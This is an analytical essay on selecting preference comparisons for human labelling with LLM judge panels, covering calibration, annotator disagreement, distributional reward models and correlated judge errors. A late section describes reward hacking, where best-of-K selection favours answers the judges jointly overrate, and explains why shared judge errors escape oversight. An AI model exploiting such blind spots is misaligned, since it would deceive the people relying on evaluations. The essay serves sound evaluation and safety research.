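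The judge's stated confidence did not track its error. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it was told only that the die was weighted, yet its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. With strong information, its predictions were almost perfect, but its confidence was only 15. Choosing the items with the lowest confidence worked no better than choosing at random.

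The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged how the two sentences relate, as Kohli's nine judges did. Lail revealed between 0 and 10 of each pair's labels, used each rule to choose a tenth of the pairs for further labels, and measured how much the added labels improved the estimates of how people had voted.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
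|---|---|
| Most ignorance (I) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest reduction in squared error from one label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy (a difference of 6.8, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 11.9). However, Lail had planned to use the reduction in squared error as the main ranking, and its advantage over entropy could have been chance (−2.2 to 9.4). Simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as either.

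The simple rule did so well because the regression gave nearly every prediction the same weight, about five labels, so the pairs differed mainly in how many real labels they already had. In pre-calibration no comparison has any, so choosing the least-labelled ones is the same as choosing at random. If λ is also the same everywhere, ranking by ignorance puts comparisons in nearly the same order as ranking by entropy, which did no better than random selection here. The method can help with a fresh pool only if the judge is much more reliable on some comparisons than others and the regression can identify which. Lail knows of no public dataset that could test this.

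### Correcting one estimate or training a model

Lail measured improvement on the same items that received the new labels. This measure suits a developer who wants to correct a judge's ratings one by one. In training, however, a label is useful for what it teaches the reward model about other comparisons, so correcting a bad mistake on one strange prompt achieves very little if nothing else in the pool resembles it.

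Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this on images with many human labels each, which let them calculate a model's regret on every image, or how much worse its prediction was than the best possible one. They then used the true regret to select which images to label, which no developer could do in practice. On a group of datasets of subjects such as plankton and tree species, accuracy over the course of training was typically 0.2% lower than with random selection when the networks learned from the full spread of labels, and 4% lower when they learned from one label per image. On a dataset of people's apparent ages, selecting by regret beat random selection, by 2.8% and 7.5% respectively. But on both the group and the age dataset, selecting by standard scores, such as the entropy of the model's prediction, generally worked better than selecting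 by true regret.

Entropy's success with images is consistent with its failure on ChaosNLI because the labels were used for different purposes. Results on subjective text are also a reason not to rely on ignorance scores for training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a model's estimates of disagreement correlated at about 0.5 with real annotator disagreement across 23 emotions in validation data. Yet when the researchers used the model to choose training labels, performance collapsed with the same ignorance score that Lail used but remained stable with entropy and random selection.

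### Why annotators disagree

Whether more labels can help also depends on why people disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested comparisons from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and identified ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more comparisons from each dataset, with moderate agreement (0.59 and 0.58 after correcting for chance). A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

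| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
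| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other displayed its command prompt, both reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements, so developers should not treat dissenting votes as simple noise.

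That conclusion is plausible, but the taxonomy can't show how much of the disagreement is noise. It has no category for careless or changeable annotators, and the team applied it only to comparisons people had disagreed on. Answers often differ in length or format even when everyone agrees on the winner. Suppose all annotators had the same tastes but picked the more popular answer only 80% of the time, as the repeated choices in the memory project suggest. Four of them would still split on 59% of comparisons, and a researcher could probably find some difference in style in most of those.

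The causes also call for different remedies. If a prompt is ambiguous, each vote mostly records how the annotator read it, so the developer would do better to clarify the prompt or train the model to ask. If one answer contains an error that half the annotators missed, a hundred more votes from similar people will still split about evenly, but one careful expert could settle the matter. Disagreement is therefore irreducible only for a given group of annotators with given instructions. In the political science tasks, clearer written rules removed much of it. Differences of taste remain, because neither experts nor better rules can resolve them.

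### One label or ten

When the aim is to learn which of two systems people prefer overall, a vote on a comparison split evenly by taste is a coin flip. A developer who knew about the split in advance could give each system half a win and spend the label elsewhere. Extra votes on the same comparison are an even worse purchase. With a budget of B labels, k of them on each comparison, the variance of the estimated win rate is

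(k × V_between + V_within) / B,

where V_between is how much the true share varies from one comparison to another and V_within is the average variance of a single vote around that share. The variance is lowest at k = 1. If the win rate is 50% and the true shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 2,000 labels on 2,000 comparisons give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, while five labels on each of 400 comparisons give 1.7.

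Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, such as two judges that a developer wants to check against the majority opinion. When the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. For example, if annotators are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the expected gap between the classifiers 1.32 times as large. Spreading those labels over three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the sampling error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The result can fail if unlabelled items are expensive or if annotators' mistakes systematically favour the worse classifier.

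If the goal is to map how people differ, a comparison split by taste becomes more valuable, but only if enough people label it. When people are evenly split, the estimated share who prefer A has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five labels, 16 with ten and 5 with a hundred. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of labels that would account for human disagreement when evaluating models. For every dataset tested, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the smallest sufficient set almost always had more than ten labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 labels per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible than spreading the same number of labels over more items.

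These findings seem to conflict with Dorner and Hardt's theorem, but the theorem assumes that each item has one correct label and that votes matter only as noisy reports of it. Pandita and colleagues found that many labels per item helped most with measures sensitive to the full distribution of responses.

The benefit of each extra label falls quickly between one label and ten. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to measure how much extra votes on an item helped to predict the votes of a whole panel. In one collection, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error (in log loss) by 0.583 and the next by 0.221. For predicting panels across the whole collection, spreading the budget evenly worked better than concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, significantly so at 14. A developer who wants a rough idea of where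 people differ should therefore start with a few labels on many comparisons, and buy ten or more only where the exact split matters.

### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't distinguish a pair that divides people evenly from a pair of nearly identical answers. Many developers also discard the size of the split by training on the majority vote, so a 3–2 result counts as much as 5–0. *Diverging Preferences* tested one such model, which predicted scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred different answers. A developer who pays for several labels on contested comparisons and then trains a model this way wastes most of the money.

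Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an early version from 2024, distributional preference learning, which can detect when something missing from the data, such as who is choosing, affects the result. In Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model, the vote depends on the difference between two scores, one drawn from each answer's distribution. A difference below 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference.

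Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and vary independently, the model predicts a tie 92% of the time and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviations are 1, it predicts ties 28% of the time and strong preferences 29% of the time, split equally between the answers. The model can therefore distinguish a near-identical pair from a divisive one, whereas an ordinary reward model would predict 50% for both. It also predicted which answer annotators preferred about as well as a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, with 66.4% accuracy on MultiPref compared with 66.3%.

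Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark graded by a language model. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 had drawn both compliant answers and refusals, and the grader preferred compliance every time. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost in five of them. The team recommends removing such prompts from tests of general ability because a developer may have good reasons to make a model refuse or ask for clarification.

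Learning a variance takes more than A-or-B choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the formula

P(A beats B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where r is an answer's mean score, s its standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't fix the scale. If r_A = r_B, the probability is 50% whatever the standard deviations are. Zhang and colleagues avoid the scale problem with their fixed thresholds for ties and strong preferences.

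Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. With the standards at −1 and +1, an answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if 84% of people would say it passes the low standard and 16% the high one. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

A model trained on MultiPref with these extra labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same kind of model without them and 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model (58.2% against 59.3%), though versions trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, did better than Bradley–Terry on both tests. The extra labels came from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rather than people, so part of the gain may come from a strong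 model's opinion of each answer, and a developer can't assume that the variances match how people differ.

A predicted spread also lets a developer train on a low percentile of an answer's predicted scores instead of the mean. Suppose one answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The tenth percentile is 0.7 for the first answer and −0.7 for the second, so training on it would favour the first, which hardly anyone dislikes, despite its lower mean. When Fang and colleagues used lower percentiles to pick the best of several answers, a separate, stronger reward model rated the chosen answers more highly.

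A mean and a variance still describe a distribution with one peak, which fits badly when half of people love an answer and half hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict several peaks, and it does so more often when human ratings of an answer are more divided. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a small set of reward functions, each representing a consistent set of preferences, that together reproduce how people split. This training doesn't require knowing who cast which vote, but without that information a developer can't check whether the people who chose the shorter answer in one comparison also chose the shorter answer in the next.

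Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, therefore call on developers to release each annotator's labels separately and to recruit annotators who reflect the population that a model will serve. They think developers should treat variation in human labels as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). Most large public preference datasets have one annotator per comparison or publish only a combined verdict. HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores and left out the comparisons with the most disagreement, although its creators had already paid for several labels on each. Researchers could study those disagreements only after the individual labels came out.

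## Does judge-chosen data become too narrow?

When comparisons are ranked by how much model judges disagree, those on which all the judges agree go to the bottom of the list, and the budget runs out before people label them. This is usually sensible, since most people will agree with the judges too. But if every judge prefers a confident answer that contains a mistake, and people would have preferred the correct one, the comparison looks easy and nobody labels it. If the next judge is trained on these labels, its training data will lack the correction. It may then make the same mistake, and the next round of selection will skip the same kind of comparison.

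Zouhar and colleagues warn of this problem in their work on choosing which translations people score. If a system translates some kind of text badly but the automatic metric gives those translations good scores, people never see them. The researchers expect this mainly from the rule that picks the lowest-scoring texts, but say that rules based on variance or discrimination could have similar problems. They did not measure how many faults their rules hid.

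Selected data can also become narrow in ways that are easier to notice. Suppose a pool holds equal numbers of creative-writing and arithmetic prompts, and the judges split on 30% of the creative-writing prompts and 5% of the arithmetic ones. The selected comparisons will then contain six times as much creative writing as arithmetic. A developer can detect this by counting the prompts of each type, and can check languages the same way. The mix of annotators depends on whom the developer recruits, not on which comparisons are selected. None of these checks reveals errors that all the judges share. Even if the selected set matches the pool's topics and languages, and a representative group of people labels it, it may contain no comparisons on which all the judges are wrong.

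### How often judges are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On Hugging Face's larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, although it compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to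 questions about images and found matching wrong answers in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% expected by chance.

These percentages don't carry over directly to preference comparisons, which have only two answers, so any two judges that are both wrong have picked the same one. For these comparisons, it matters whether judges make errors on the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier judges, including ones from different companies. For the nine judges Kohli tested, the correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench's preference comparisons.

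In Kohli's results on sentence pairs, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 pairs, but the majority of the hundred human annotators disagreed with them on 29 of those, or 9.1%. With independent judges, the figure would have been about 0.02%. In about half of these errors, the judges saw a contradiction where people saw none.

The error rate among claims that two judges both accept varies a great deal between tasks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false. On three other datasets, the figure ranged from 8% to 37%. A developer therefore can't assume that the error rate from someone else's benchmark applies to a new pool.

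Some shared errors are also less serious because people disagreed about the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave language models 84 cases that a decision model, a different type of judge, had confidently got wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so. But human raters had been unanimous on only 5 of the 72 cases that came from outside HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Physicians had been unanimous on all 12 HealthBench cases.

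### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, a developer can't find the judges' shared errors by studying their scores more closely. Suppose every judge gives an answer 7 out of 10. The answer may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 4 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. The scores and the disagreement between the judges are the same in both cases.

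In a simple version of their model, each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u. With J judges,

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

The error that judges share doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement, so a panel with a large shared error can show the same disagreement as a panel with none. Adding judges reduces only the independent part of the average error. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces the random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's but leaves the panel almost as biased as one member. Averaging can therefore turn several low-confidence wrong verdicts into one high-confidence wrong verdict, which moves the comparison further down the list for human annotation. Ahn acknowledges that weighting judges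 by reliability doesn't solve this either.

### A worked example with a random reserve

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 comparisons, the judges disagree with each other on 1,500 and agree on 8,500. People would overrule the judges on 510 (6%) of the comparisons where they agree. If the developer can afford only 1,000 labels and uses them all on comparisons where the judges disagree, it will find none of those 510.

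Suppose the developer instead sets aside 200 of the labels for agreed comparisons drawn at random. This random reserve should find about 12 shared errors (6% of 200). Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of the total, with a standard error of

8,500 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 143.

The 95% range is therefore roughly 230 to 790. That is imprecise, but it tells the developer that there are hundreds of shared errors in the pool and not a handful. If all 1,000 labels go to comparisons drawn at random from the whole pool, about 850 fall on agreed comparisons. They find about 51 shared errors, and the standard error drops to 69. (Both standard errors would be slightly smaller with a correction for the finite size of the pool.)

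The table also includes the errors each plan finds among the split comparisons. In Kohli's data, the panel's majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where at least one judge dissented, and the same rate is assumed in the table.

| Plan | Labels on splits | Labels on agreed | Errors found in splits | Shared errors found | Standard error of estimated total of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
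| Splits only | 1,000 | 0 | 369 | 0 | No estimate |
| Random reserve | 800 | 200 | 295 | 12 | 143 |
| Fully random | 150 | 850 | 55 | 51 | 69 |

Defenders of judge selection can point to the first row, where labelling only the comparisons that split the judges finds 369 of the panel's mistakes, more than three times as many as the fully random plan. In Kohli's data, 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes were on pairs where the judges had not been unanimous. Of the 200 random labels in the reserve, 188 would go to comparisons that the judges had got right.

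Random samples also miss rare problems. If a fault affects ten of the agreed comparisons, the reserve has a 79% chance of missing all ten, and even the fully random sample has a 35% chance. A developer worried about a known danger, such as wrong drug doses, would do better to search the pool for prompts about drugs and have people label those.

The reserve finds fewer mistakes overall, because it gives up 74 errors in the splits to find 12 among the agreed comparisons. The reason to keep it is that it lets the developer estimate how many agreed comparisons the judges get wrong. Without any labels on those comparisons, the developer can't tell whether the number is five or two thousand. A reserve of 50 labels would cost $37 at the memory project's rate and have a 95% chance of including at least one shared error, but the estimated total of shared errors would have a standard error of 285.

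All these figures rest on the assumption that one label shows what most people prefer, which is optimistic for real preference data. If each annotator picks the more popular answer with probability 0.8, the rate that fits the repeated choices in the memory project, a reserve of 200 would produce about 47 labels that differ from the judges' choices. About 38 would be noise, and only 9 or 10 would come from the 12 real errors. The developer can subtract the expected noise, but the standard error of the estimated total then rises from 143 to about 425, nearly as large as the 510 errors being estimated. For the fully random plan, it rises from 69 to about 206.

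The same noise makes existing results hard to interpret. Ba and colleagues found that a panel's majority disagreed with the human verdict on 19.5% of the comparisons about which the panel was most certain. Annotators who are right 80% of the time would produce about that rate even if the panel made no mistakes. Asking four more people about each of the 47 contradictions would settle most of them, but it would take 188 more labels, almost doubling the number the reserve needs. A reserve therefore works best for errors that annotators recognise reliably, such as a false statement that an expert has time to check.

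### From one judge to the next

The gap persists only if the selected labels train a later judge and that judge makes the same mistakes. There is less evidence for this part of the argument than for shared errors.

The most direct route is for the developer to use the judges' own verdicts as labels for the 8,500 agreed comparisons. In the example, 510 wrong labels would then enter the training data alongside only 1,000 human labels. Goel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this is a poor way to correct shared mistakes. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when the two models' mistakes were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement (−0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy). A new judge trained on the verdicts of similar judges would probably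 learn little from them.

If the developer trains only on human labels, the outcome depends on what the new judge can learn from comparisons on which the old judges disagreed. Suppose all the old judges favour long answers. They agree when one answer is much longer, so they disagree mostly on answers of similar length, and people's votes on those provide little information about length. But the old judges may also disagree when the longer answer has an obvious flaw. The new judge could learn from labels on those comparisons that people put less weight on length than the old judges did, and it might correct the bias without ever seeing a comparison on which they agreed. No published study appears to have followed preference judges through this loop, so the claim that the gap persists rests only on argument so far.

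The closest experiments come from active learning, where a model chooses which examples people label for its own training. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes a 2009 warning from Burr Settles that a training set built this way is tied to the model that selected it. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested this in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* by training one model on data selected by another. With three types of text classifier and four datasets, the second model beat one trained on random data in only 37.5% of the reported results. On movie reviews, a neural network reached 67.2% accuracy when trained on a random fifth of the pool and 65.1% when trained on a fifth selected by an older type of classifier. For finding names in text, however, selected data consistently helped the second model.

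Lowell and colleagues used models that predate today's language models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) examined transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found that it is generally reasonable to train one transformer on data selected by another. This works less well when the two models would have selected different examples.

These experiments measured overall performance, so they don't show whether any particular mistake survived. A new judge that would have picked much the same comparisons as the old one will probably learn well from the old judge's selection, but it is also more likely to miss the same mistakes. A developer could switch judges, see good overall accuracy, and still have the same undetected errors.

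Training a chatbot to please the judges could make shared errors more common. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest panel score. Leaving aside any constant offset in the scores, they prove that the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most

√(2v log K)

on average, where v is a bound on how widely the panel's average error varies. With v = 1, the limit rises from 1.2 for two answers to 3.0 for a hundred. This is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. But picking the highest score favours answers that the judges overrate, and the judges' disagreement won't reveal the part of the error that they share. If training has a similar effect, the 6% in the example would go out of date as the chatbot learned.

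### Other safeguards and their costs

Quotas by domain take little effort to add, and in the translation experiments the selection rules still beat random selection when quotas were used. Quotas keep one topic from displacing another, but within each topic the rule can still pick only split comparisons. Applying the quotas to the reserve as well would help a little. If 200 labels are spread evenly over ten domains, each domain gets 20. That would be enough to notice if the judges were wrong half the time on legal questions, but too few to measure an error rate of 6%.

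Choosing judges from different model families is a popular safeguard, and its effect is disappointing. Gorbett and colleagues give the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20%, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% while leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. More accurate judges therefore help more than more varied ones in this case, although accurate judges also tend to make more similar mistakes. If ρ rose to 0.5 as the error rates fell to 15%, the probability would be 8.6%.

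The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Kohli found that in each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's effective number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

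A developer can also use signals that don't come from the judges, such as how closely a prompt resembles those that people have already labelled. A separate model, or even a count of shared words, could measure this, and the developer could send unfamiliar prompts to people even when the judges agree. The diversity rule in the translation experiments likewise ignored the quality metric, so it could pick texts that the metric rated as faultless. However, the judges' shared errors may not be concentrated on unfamiliar prompts. A bias toward long answers, for example, would affect the most ordinary requests, and a familiarity score would not detect it.

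Contradictions can expose some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and their opposites. Two models that accept both versions must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model rejected the true version, so its two answers were consistent, just as correct answers would be. For preference comparisons, the nearest equivalent is swapping the order of the answers, which the selection pipeline already does. Swapping exposes judges that always pick the first answer but not judges that consistently pick the longer one.

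The labels from a reserve can also guide later searches. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a detector on the models' activations to rank those claims by how likely they were to be false. In the top tenth of its ranking, 31–48% of the claims were false, compared with 5–18% in a random selection. On new kinds of data, the probability that it ranked a false claim above a true one fell from 0.82 to about 0.65. A developer would need access to the models' activations and many more than 12 known errors to train such a detector.

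Checking the panel against one stronger judge is cheaper than hiring people, but Afrin and Shihab show that when the stronger judge makes a mistake, the whole panel appears to have erred together, and the developer can't tell which is wrong. They suggest using two checks whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate judge. For questions of taste, which no program can verify, two people who label independently could serve the same purpose.

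A developer who changes the judges needs to measure the new judges' errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, and underrate more accurate ones. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for finding mistakes that judges share. The developer can do this without buying new labels by running the new panel on comparisons that people have already labelled and weighting each label by its sampling probability.

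A model in training keeps changing its answers, and new answers require new labels. A fresh reserve of 200 costs $148 at the memory project's rate, so ten rounds would cost $1,480. Skipping the later rounds would be risky even if the first went well, because Lowell and colleagues found that an early advantage over random selection doesn't always last.
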